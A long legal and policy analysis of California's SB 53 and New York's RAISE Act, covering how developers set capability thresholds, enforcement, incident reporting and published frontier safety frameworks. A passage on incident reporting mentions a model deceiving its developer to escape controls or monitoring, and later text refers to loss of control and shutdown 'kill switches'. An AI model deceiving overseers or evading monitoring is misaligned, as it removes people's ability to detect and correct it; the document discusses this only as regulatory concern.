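SB 53 defines catastrophic risk, and a developer cannot adopt a narrower definition for the purposes of the law. The definition requires both a certain scale of harm and one of three kinds of conduct by the model. Future of Privacy Forum incorrectly lists these as alternatives, which would make any expert-level help with a weapon a catastrophic risk regardless of the scale of harm.

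The September amendments narrowed the range of cyberattacks that a developer's thresholds must cover. The July version of the bill had included assisting in a cyberattack among a model's dangerous capabilities. The enacted definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a criminal uses a model to help write malicious software and directs the attack personally, the damage probably falls outside the definition, even if it exceeds $1 billion. Companies may still set thresholds for that kind of help, but SB 53 does not clearly require it.

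The drafters also removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct", so the harm must now come from a single incident. A thousand unconnected thefts of $2 million each, by the same model acting without supervision, would cause $2 billion of damage but might not count as a catastrophic risk.

The law also excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. When a developer sets its biology threshold, it can therefore ignore help that a textbook already provides, but not help available only from a competitor's model. This partly follows the Working Group's advice to consider the risk that models add beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. The remaining exclusions cover lawful activity of the federal government, harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to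 the harm, and falls in share value.

Within these limits, the developer decides:

- **where the threshold lies**, such as help for a complete novice or only for a trained scientist
- **how to measure it**, whether by benchmark, human trial, expert opinion or a mixture of them
- **what happens when a model reaches it**, from closer monitoring to a halt in development

SB 53 does not require a developer to stop at any level of risk. The July amendments would have required the developer to state what it would do at each threshold, but the enacted text requires only a description of how it approaches "applying mitigations". A framework that promised only to warn customers after a model reached the highest tier would look terrible, but it would probably satisfy the clause. Both committee analyses say the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

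### Whether a threshold has to be measurable

The statute does not define "threshold" or require thresholds to be measurable. A framework with no thresholds is a different case from one whose thresholds are too vague to test.

A developer with no thresholds could argue that it only has to describe its approach, and that its approach is to judge each model as a whole. The committee's September summary gives this argument some support. It says the bill requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks, which suggests that a company might comply by admitting that it does not do so.

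The bill's text, however, suggests that developers must have thresholds, because it refers to "thresholds used by the large frontier developer". The drafters knew how to make a practice optional, since the July draft covered how, "if at all", a developer left certain models out of its protocol. They used no such words for thresholds. Later in the same analysis, the committee says that the framework must explain how the developer assesses risk, "including the capability thresholds the developer will use". California courts sometimes consult committee analyses when a statute is unclear, but this one contains support for both readings.

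SB 53 is better read as requiring a large frontier developer to set at least one threshold. The law penalises failure to publish a "compliant document", and a document that skipped one of the ten matters would be hard to call compliant. A framework that covered biological weapons but ignored loss of control would have a similar problem, because the law defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risks, which include loss of control.

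A loose threshold is legally much safer for the developer than a precise one. Nothing in the clause requires a number, a named test or a result that outsiders can reproduce. The legislature also described leading companies' existing published frameworks as an industry best practice. Some of those frameworks use qualitative thresholds, which the legislature is unlikely to have outlawed without saying so.

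The state's best counter-argument comes from the same finding, which calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Courts must also interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. A judge might use both to reject a threshold so vague that nobody could tell whether a model had reached it, such as "an unacceptable level of capability". But findings do not create duties by themselves. The drafters had also deleted both the demand for specific detail and the audit that would have exposed unclear passages, so a court would probably hesitate to restore a requirement of precision.

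The Future of Privacy Forum explains what the framework must contain, including governance, safeguards and cybersecurity, but does not discuss thresholds. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses says that developers must disclose capability thresholds and document the safeguards they apply when a model exceeds them, but it does not say how precise a threshold has to be. Parts of its analysis still describe the July version of the bill. Based on SB 53's text, the most natural advice is for developers to publish at least one threshold for each kind of catastrophic risk and explain how they will judge whether a model has reached it.

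### Revising a framework

A large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so it may review the framework and decide to change nothing. The September amendments added this requirement.

If a developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The public can then compare the versions and see the stated reasons for changes such as a higher threshold. But no official approves the change, and the law does not say what counts as a good justification. A developer could meet the requirement by saying that its competitors had released similar models, if that was the true reason.

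On a literal reading, the 30 days also let a company raise a threshold on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that would have crossed the old one, and publish the new framework almost a month later. The Attorney General could argue that the company had to comply with the framework it had published, since the law treats publishing and complying as parts of one duty. The company would also have to publish its transparency report by the time of release. That report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, which would be difficult to do without revealing the change or misleading readers, so a careful company would publish the new framework before releasing the model.

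### What the state can enforce

Section 22757.15 allows a civil penalty when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send a compliant document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its own framework

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue cutoff, one penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. The law does not explain how to count violations, so a company that skipped the same test on five models might have committed one violation or five.

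The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, although smaller companies that train a frontier model also have to publish a basic transparency report, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's general law against unlawful business practices might allow penalties against these smaller companies. It might also help the Attorney General seek a court order against a large developer, because SB 53 provides for such orders only in whistleblower cases.

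A developer must publish its framework, but may redact it to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Thresholds can be redacted on the same grounds. A company could legitimately hide the details of a test for weapons knowledge, but this would make it harder for outsiders to judge whether the threshold was sensible.

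How much the Attorney General can enforce depends on how the company has written its framework. If the company promises that two senior managers will approve every release above a certain tier, and only one does, the breach is plain. If it promises "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General has to persuade a court that the safeguards were inappropriate, which begins to resemble arguing a negligence case. Companies thus partly decide how much a court may examine, and those that write vaguely may face more argument about what was reasonable than they expect.

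A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about its compliance with its framework. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, which partly meets the industry's request that the ban apply only to intentional falsehoods.

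This ban may be the state's best way to challenge a badly chosen threshold. A company may be telling the truth when it says its model is below its own threshold. If it adds that the model poses no catastrophic risk, it has made a claim about risk as the statute defines it, and the Attorney General can use outside evidence to show that the claim was misleading. The company would then have to defend the claim as reasonable, probably by producing its tests. It could avoid this by reporting only that the model is below its threshold. SB 53 therefore gives the state some power over the substance of a company's judgement, but mostly when the company makes the broader claim about catastrophic risk.

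Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office may let developers meet the reporting duty through a federal rule that is at least as strict. The July draft counted any theft of model weights as an incident. The enacted law counts a theft only if it results in death or injury, although the harm from stolen weights may come long after the theft.

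The Working Group had let lawmakers decide which events developers must report, and the lawmakers mostly chose events that have already caused harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer must report that even if nobody is hurt.

Because a model's first crossing of a threshold no longer counts as an incident, the state may not learn of it at the time. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. Officials will usually have to wait to learn of other crossings until the developer releases the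 model and publishes its transparency report.

**Whistleblowers.** Breaches of a framework often happen inside a company, where the Attorney General cannot see them. SB 53 makes a large developer's breach of its framework a violation of state law, which closes much of the gap in whistleblower protection that the Working Group had found. Employees responsible for critical safety risks have special protection when they report a breach. Other employees can rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. Contractors were removed from the bill's protections in September, and the committee noted that outside testers and auditors would not be covered.

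The state will need technical help to use these powers. The Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, estimated that it would spend about $2 million a year on eight lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. It said it could not do the work without extra money. The estimate appears to predate the transfer of incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. These staff could spot a missing document or a missed deadline, but would probably need the consultants to judge a claim about a model's knowledge of virology.

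### Who can change the definitions

By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the Department of Technology must recommend whether the legislature should update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how early a company can tell that the law applies to it, how simple the definitions are, and whether outsiders can check them. These criteria come from the Working Group, which also advised lawmakers to keep scope thresholds adjustable. But the Department can only advise, so any change to the definitions needs a new act.

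The committee thought the Department might recommend defining SB 53's scope by what models can do. Even then, a model's test results would determine only whether the law applied to it. The Department's yearly task does not include proposing the capability thresholds at which a developer must act or reviewing the ones that companies choose, and SB 53 assigns neither job to any other state body.

### Due care without a duty

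SB 53 does mention "due care", another name for reasonable care. In section 1(p), the last of the opening findings, the legislature states that it intends to create more transparency, but that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" in proportion to the scale of the foreseeable risks.

This describes what the legislature hoped developers would do. The sections that impose duties do not require developers to take due care, and the list of violations does not include carelessness. The Attorney General therefore cannot collect a penalty under SB 53 just by proving that a company chose a reckless threshold. The drafters also softened a neighbouring finding between July and September, changing "growing evidence" to "concern" that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks unless companies developed it with reasonable precaution.

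A person injured by a model could still cite the finding in section 1(p) as evidence that the legislature expected more from developers than disclosure, but the duty of care itself would have to come from ordinary negligence law. Under section 5(c), the act's duties add to those under other laws and do not relieve anyone of them, so a developer cannot defeat a negligence claim just by showing that it followed its framework.

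## New York's RAISE Act, drafted in parallel

New York made the same change as California within a year. On 27 March 2025, State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have let the state judge whether a developer's safeguards were good enough. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a replacement that takes most of its wording from SB 53, including the clause on developer-defined thresholds.

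Gounardes and Alex Bores, the bill's Assembly sponsor, started with a text much closer to SB 1047 than Wiener's SB 53, which that spring was still mainly a whistleblower bill.

### The bill as introduced

The first text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), S6953, used SB 1047's terms "critical harm" and "safety and security protocol" but gave them its own definitions. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The harm had to come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model that acted with limited human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

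The protocol had to specify reasonable protections and procedures that would appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm if the developer carried them out successfully. It also had to be detailed enough for an outsider to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it.

The bill applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, as in SB 1047, or a smaller model distilled from one. Newsom had complained six months earlier that SB 1047 missed small but dangerous models. The distillation rule partly addressed that complaint, though only for companies above the spending threshold.

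### What the legislature passed in June

In June 2025, while SB 53 still had no framework clause, the legislature passed S6953-B, the bill's second amended version. In this version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the protocol now only had to "describe" reasonable protections. But the protections still had to be reasonable, so the Attorney General could have argued that a protocol describing weak ones broke the law.

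Removing the clause on outside checking mattered more. The replacement text required the protocol to "enable the large developer or third party to comply" with the act, but set no standard for how precise the protocol's commitments had to be. Developers still had to describe their testing procedure in detail and record their tests well enough for others to repeat them.

The legislature also dropped the March text's yearly independent audits and its protections for employees who reported dangerous activities. *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, lists a yearly audit among the act's requirements, but S6953-B contains none. Neither the audits nor the employee protections returned in 2026. Illinois included independent audits in a similar law, SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, according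 to Infobae.

Two important duties remained from the March version. Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also could not deploy a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Deployment included using the model in-house for anything except development, evaluation or legal compliance, so the ban was about as broad as SB 1047's.

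Neither duty uses SB 1047's phrase "reasonable care". SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards, so a company whose safeguards proved inadequate could have defended itself by showing that it had chosen them carefully. New York's bill required the safeguards themselves to be appropriate, which is stricter if read literally. But a court would probably still have used negligence law to decide whether a safeguard was appropriate or a risk unreasonable.

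S6953-B would also have given courts less direction than SB 1047, which listed four considerations for judging care and told developers to consider federal and state guidance. S6953-B has no such list, and mentions industry best practice only as something for developers to consider in a yearly review of their protocols. A law firm wrote on JD Supra that the meaning of "unreasonable risk" was a question for "subsequent regulation or litigation". Since S6953-B gave no agency the power to make rules, the definition would have had to come from litigation or another act.

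On misuse by outsiders, the June text was more lenient than the March one. In March, a developer was responsible for harm inflicted by someone else if its activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely. In June, three conditions replaced this:

- the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm
- the other person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence" of those activities
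- a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it

These conditions resemble the tests that courts use in lawsuits over defective products, and they addressed the complaint, also made in California, that developers would be liable for whatever a criminal did with their models. But "probable" is a hard standard to meet for rare catastrophes. Releasing a model might raise the chance of a biological attack from one in a million to one in a thousand without making an attack probable. If a court had read the word strictly, the deployment ban would have done little about terrorism and would have applied mainly to models that cause harm on their own.

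The Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, as well as an injunction. Unlike SB 1047's main fine, New York's did not depend on harm or an imminent threat. The March text had set the maximum at 5% of what the developer had spent on computing power for its frontier models for a first violation, and 15% for later ones. For a company that had spent $1 billion, the change cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $50 million to $10 million.

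Neither version mentioned capability thresholds. A developer could have used them in its tests, but staying below its own threshold would not have been a defence if the model still posed an unreasonable risk.

### The December negotiation

In December 2025 Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the RAISE Act's text with a near copy of SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, which relied on people who had seen the document. AI companies had been asking for a bill closer to California's. Leading the Future, a political action committee that supports the AI industry, was also running advertisements against Bores's campaign for Congress, claiming that his bill would "crush jobs".

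A person familiar with the talks told Axios that the proposal removed the requirement for detailed safety standards, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and requirements that would have covered future models from foreign developers such as DeepSeek. The person also said it removed the reporting of security incidents. That can't be entirely right if the proposal followed SB 53, which requires incident reports. The person may have meant the theft of model weights. S6953-B required developers to report such a theft if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

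Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that the talks seemed to reach a stalemate and that Hochul treated her proposal as a best offer. The legislators eventually accepted SB 53's text as the base and won some changes to it. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. Their safety plans would have to explain in "detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California's law uses the word "approach". A new state office would oversee the act. According to DWT, Hochul reportedly wanted a flat maximum penalty of $1 million but agreed to $3 million for repeat violations.

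The sponsors did not get back the deployment ban or the scope threshold based on computing costs. Route Fifty points out that a revenue threshold can miss companies that raise billions from investors before they sell much, as well as Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenues. The final text does not require developers to warn about an unsafe model in their safety plans, although Route Fifty reports that they would have to do so instead of withholding the model. The nearest equivalent is the transparency report, in which a large developer must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model, even if the results are alarming.

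Hochul signed S6953-B on 19 December on the understanding that the legislature would replace it. In a memo quoted in DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she wrote that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". This was a fair criticism of "appropriate safeguards" and "unreasonable risk", since S6953-B defined neither. She could have addressed it by adding factors for a court to consider, as SB 1047 had done, or by having a state agency issue guidance, but her solution was to remove both standards.

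The memo also promised frameworks with "standardized criteria". The replacement standardises the subjects every framework must cover, but lets each company choose its own criteria for deciding whether a model is dangerous.

In the governor's announcement, reposted by EIN Presswire as *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, Hochul called the result a "unified benchmark" with California, while Bores said it moved beyond SB 53 "in significant ways".

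### S8828 and the end of the deployment ban

The chapter amendment, S8828, reached the legislature on 6 January 2026 and passed its second chamber on 11 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Hochul signed it on 27 March. S6953-B had become law on 19 December and was due to take effect on the ninetieth day after that, 19 March. On paper, New York therefore seems to have had a ban on deploying unreasonably dangerous models for eight days, until S8828 postponed the act to 1 January 2027. The ban probably made no practical difference, because both chambers had already passed the replacement.

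S8828, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the entire 2025 article and replaces it with text that requires a frontier AI framework. The framework must cover the same ten matters as California's, including "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The definition of catastrophic risk also follows California's, including its list of crimes.

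| | S6953, introduced March 2025 | S6953-B, passed June 2025 | S8828, signed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computing power for frontier models | The same | Over $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, including affiliates |
| Models distilled from a frontier model | Covered | Covered if the computing power cost over $5 million | Covered only if training took more than 10^26 operations |
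| Written plan | Specifies reasonable protections | Describes reasonable protections | Describes in detail how the developer handles ten matters |
| Condition for deployment | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | The same | A current disclosure statement and payment of fees |
| Independent audits | Yearly | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 5% of computing costs, then 15% | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

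The repeal removed both the ban and the duty to implement appropriate safeguards. It also ended the state's right to see a nearly unredacted copy of a developer's safety plan on request, and the developer's duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated. A developer must keep redacted information for five years, but S8828 doesn't expressly entitle anyone in government to read it. The Attorney General lost the express power to seek an injunction under the act, though New York's general law against repeated illegality in business might allow one.

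In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Michael Borgia, a partner at Davis Wright Tremaine, says the old protocol and the new framework have "a lot of similarities", with more emphasis on risk assessment and mitigation in the framework. That is a reasonable comparison of the two documents, but the protocol came with a separate duty to make the model acceptably safe. A developer that wrote an excellent protocol could still have broken the law by releasing a model that didn't meet that duty.

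Under the one remaining bar on deployment, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but includes nothing about whether the model is safe. It must be renewed at least every two years. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

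The RAISE Act, like SB 53, uses the phrase "due care" only in its opening findings, which create no duty that the Attorney General can enforce. Ordinary negligence law still applies.

### Faster reports, but of fewer incidents

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when the developer determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't delay its report by keeping an investigation open. New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

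S8828 keeps the incident-reporting deadline from the 2025 bill, S6953-B, but changes the definition of an incident. S6953-B covered stolen weights, failed safety controls and models acting without a user's request, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. S8828 uses California's narrower definition, so a developer need not report the theft of a dangerous model's weights unless someone is hurt. Neither bill requires a developer to report an incident when a model first crosses a capability threshold, so the shorter deadline gives officials no earlier warning of dangerous capabilities.

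### What "in detail" could change

California requires large developers to describe how they "approach" each of the ten matters, while New York requires them to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each one. DWT's guide to the amended RAISE Act doesn't discuss this difference, and summarises New York's clause as requiring a developer to "explain how" it deals with each matter.

"Handles" is probably the less important change. An "approach" can be little more than a set of principles, whereas "handles" suggests what a company actually does. A framework that promised to be "guided by science" in setting thresholds would fit New York's wording poorly. But most developers' frameworks already describe some procedures, so the new verb alone would not require much more of them.

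"In detail" could matter more, because the Attorney General may seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a "compliant document". Suppose a framework says that the company will add safeguards when its safety team judges that a model gives "significant help" with biological weapons. This would probably satisfy SB 53, but New York's Attorney General could argue that the company had not described its assessment in detail, because the framework names no tests and does not explain what help counts as significant.

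The drafting history strengthens that argument. California's drafters removed the words "in specific detail" from SB 53, so a court there would hesitate to read them back in. New York's legislators bargained for the word "detail" after the governor offered a text without it, so a court there would have good reason to give the word some effect.

However, a description can be detailed without giving a precise threshold. A company could explain over ten pages how a panel of virologists reviews the evidence and still leave the outcome to the panel's judgement. It could also define a threshold in detail but set it far too high. The act doesn't specify how much detail is enough, and developers may redact details of tests that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The wording can therefore push companies to state their thresholds more clearly, but it gives the state no control over where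 companies set them.

The effect might still reach California. A company has little reason to publish a detailed framework for New York and a vaguer one for California, because readers could compare the two. If it uses one document for both states, California's Attorney General can also enforce every specific commitment the company makes to satisfy New York.

### The new office and its power to make rules

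The new office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, which has regulated cybersecurity at financial companies for almost a decade. S8828 lets the office adopt rules to implement the act "as needed". DWT contrasts this with SB 53, which does not give the agency responsible for it broad rulemaking power. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency, such as requiring developers to send it their frameworks.

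The office could use this power to define "in detail." For example, a rule could require developers to include in their frameworks the tests for every threshold, the results that would count as reaching it, and their reasons for choosing that level. All of this concerns the description of a threshold, which the act already requires. A rule could also require developers to tell the office when a model first reaches one of their thresholds. California's July 2025 draft included this requirement, but Wiener removed it in September. New York's office might be able to add it without a new act.

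A rule that set the thresholds themselves would be much harder to defend in court. The act refers to thresholds "used by" the developer, and the additional requirements it mentions concern reporting and publication. New York courts also limit what an agency can do with a general power to make rules. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a public health council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the council had made policy choices on which the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree. A developer could argue that choosing an acceptable level of risk is just as political, and that the legislature took that choice away from the state when it repealed the deployment ban.

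An ambitious rule might also attract a federal challenge. On 11 December 2025, eight days before Hochul signed the original act, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they considered too burdensome. DWT thinks the New York and California acts could be "prime targets", and that the federal government might attack disclosure duties like New York's as compelled speech. A requirement to justify a threshold would be more vulnerable to that argument than a requirement to report a test score.

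The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), does not appear to have proposed or adopted any rule on frameworks by late November 2026. On 10 November the state opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027. In its guidance, as described by National Law Review, the department tells them to file summaries of their assessments of risk from in-house use within 30 days of each quarter's end. Attorney General Letitia James, who would bring any case for breach of a framework, announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

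Infobae reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, part of the state's public university system, will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and review companies' frameworks with DIGIT. Hochul announced the centre in January with $55 million in donations and capital. Its researchers could tell DIGIT which thresholds are too vague to test, and their findings could support a rule or a lawsuit. But the act does not require a developer to get approval for its framework, so a poor review would not by itself stop a release.

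From 2028 the office must also report to the governor and legislature every year, and it may recommend changes to any part of the act. It could therefore propose minimum standards for capability thresholds, though the legislature would have to enact them. Under SB 53, the task of California's Department of Technology is limited to the definitions of the models and companies the law covers.

Hochul may ask for more before then. In September 2026 she said the state was considering additions to the act, including "kill switches" to isolate or shut down an advanced model that was out of control, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down the models they controlled.

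## Thresholds that developers published under SB 53

Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to follow the frontier AI frameworks they publish, so their obligations depend on which document counts as the framework. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep two documents, one written to comply with the law and one setting out the company's own policy.

### Which documents count

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish its plan, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, loss of control, sabotage by AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic states that this is its framework for SB 53, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy "will remain our voluntary safety policy".

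On 28 May 2026, almost five months after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, its first document written for the law (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI identifies it as the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53, and it also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice on general-purpose AI. It is unclear which document OpenAI relied on between January and May. The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate, since it was already public and was the document at issue when a watchdog accused OpenAI in February of breaking SB 53.

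Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers most of the subjects SB 53 lists, so it could serve as Google's compliance document, but Google may have a separate one. The overview and scope sections of the framework, version 3.1 of 17 April, do not mention SB 53. Google DeepMind dates the previous version to 22 September 2025, a week before Newsom signed the law.

xAI was more explicit. The framework that xAI (2025) last updated on 30 December states that it complies with the act, and xAI (2026) issued another version effective 30 June. METR had found that xAI's earlier policy relied heavily on benchmark scores. If the new framework does too, its thresholds should be easier to check from outside than most.

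### Biological weapons thresholds compared

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have a lower and a higher threshold for biological weapons. Anthropic's wording below comes from its voluntary policy and related documents. Anthropic's compliance framework has its own tiers, which may be worded differently.

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Help that creates a material risk of attacks doing "significant but not severe harm" | Help in developing such weapons (2025 wording) |
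| Whose ability | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources | People with basic science or engineering backgrounds |
| Higher threshold | Enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention | Help that adds expected harm "at severe scale" | Significant help towards weapons far more damaging than COVID-19 (before a later rewording) |
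| Whose ability | Experts, or the model itself | Actors with low to medium resources | For example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources |
| How the company tests | Proxy tests with preset performance levels, then expert evidence and an overall judgement | "Early warning" tests, then analysis with internal and outside experts as needed | Automated tests and trials with human experts |
| What follows | No release unless safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable | A review of the remaining risk before external release | At the lower level, output filters, access controls, a bug bounty and protection of the weights |

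OpenAI's lower threshold depends on the expertise of the people a model helps, while Google's depends on their resources. A trained virologist working alone on a small budget is a low-resourced actor, so Google would count a model's help in making a known pathogen if that help created enough risk. OpenAI puts a model that only "lowers barriers to experts" in Tier 1, its lowest tier. Tier 2 covers help to novices, and help to an expert reaches Tier 3 only if the threat is new. In practice, a model that is very useful to a virologist will often be useful to a biology graduate too, which reduces but does not eliminate the difference between the two companies' thresholds.

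Google's thresholds also differ in that OpenAI asks whether a person could complete a task with the model's help, while Google asks how much harm would follow in certain "reference scenarios". Google's staff therefore have to estimate how likely an attack is and how many people it would hurt. Google's threshold gives no casualty figure. The lower level, which Google added in April, makes the framework fit SB 53 better, since the law's definition of harm starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

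OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Google compares it with a world without generative AI. Because these baselines are fixed, neither company can argue that its model adds little because competitors' models already give the same help. But Google allows that argument when it decides whether its safeguards are good enough. If another company's public model has reached the same level with weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that releasing its own would add little risk. This is sensible for a single decision, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful one would lower the standard for all of them.

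Developers make fairly loose commitments about what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. Google recommends a security level for a model at its higher threshold and requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release. But it may accept weaker security if that matches what others apply to similar models. OpenAI's SB 53 document promises "appropriate" mitigations and a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, but it does not tie particular safeguards to any tier. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company did not designate for SB 53, is stricter because it ties security and safeguards to its "High" and "Critical" levels. The cyber and biological tiers in the two documents are very similar, so OpenAI kept much of the threshold wording in its SB 53 document but left out some of the commitments attached to it.

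### Whether outsiders could see a line crossed

OpenAI says its system of biological tiers "quantifies model capabilities", but the framework contains no test scores. OpenAI sets the performance levels in advance without publishing them there. The examples for the tiers also overlap, so a biologist reading a conversation with a model would struggle to tell which tier it belonged to. A Tier 1 model can troubleshoot common failures and give step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, while a Tier 2 model gives detailed information that enables "accurate and successful troubleshooting".

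OpenAI's tests can help to show that a model is below a threshold, but they cannot establish that it has reached one. The company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Anthropic did the same with its most advanced model in 2025. Because of this caution, an announced crossing often reflects the limits of testing. When no crossing is announced, outsiders do not know whether the model was far below the threshold or whether the company's experts had argued about it for weeks.

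Google sets "alert thresholds" that should give warning before a model reaches a higher threshold. Google does not publish the alert thresholds in its biological weapons section, and it can change them. If a model reaches an alert threshold but Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the higher threshold, its response may include updating the alert threshold. This can be justified, for example if a test turns out to be too easy, but readers would need to know the old and new alert thresholds and the model's results to judge whether it was.

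Outside testers also usually cannot tell that a model has crossed a biological threshold unless the company discloses it. The thresholds concern what a model could do without safeguards, but the public gets the version with safeguards. If that version refuses to discuss a pathogen, the tester learns something about the filters but very little about what the model could do without them.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an independent review based on what Anthropic disclosed, examined the company's finding that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not reached the higher chemical and biological threshold, known as CB-2. Much of the finding depended on experts judging the model's strategic advice and original ideas. The reviewers warned that fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. Replacing one or two of them might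 have changed the result, so the finding is hard to treat as a measurement, though it may still be correct.

*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, focuses on the new lower levels and the higher security standard for misuse risks. METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies mentions SB 53 but dates from December 2025, before the law applied. None of these reviews checks a whole framework against the ten matters that SB 53 requires it to address.

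### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Anthropic substantially rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy with version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026. An earlier version used capability thresholds to determine when Anthropic had to strengthen its protections, and "Required Safeguards" to set the standard they had to meet. The new version relied on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had also dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

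Anthropic had named the Frontier Compliance Framework as its SB 53 document, so the law's duty to justify material changes did not apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. The law therefore did not require Anthropic's published explanation for the change, which was that it wanted to avoid slowing down while others continued. It is unclear whether Anthropic revised its compliance framework at the same time. If that framework had also contained the pledge, removing the pledge would almost certainly have been a material change.

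In December, Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would ensure that companies could not "quietly" abandon their safety commitments as models improved or competition grew. Anthropic abandoned this commitment openly, since it published the new policy and the press noticed. But the law did not require it to do so openly. A company that keeps its most demanding promises in a voluntary document can change them without having to explain the change to the state.

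SB 53 partly covers the voluntary policy, because its ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk. If Anthropic claimed to follow a safeguard in its Responsible Scaling Policy and did not, the Attorney General could have a case. He could not rely on a breach of the compliance framework, so he would have to show that the statement was materially false or misleading.

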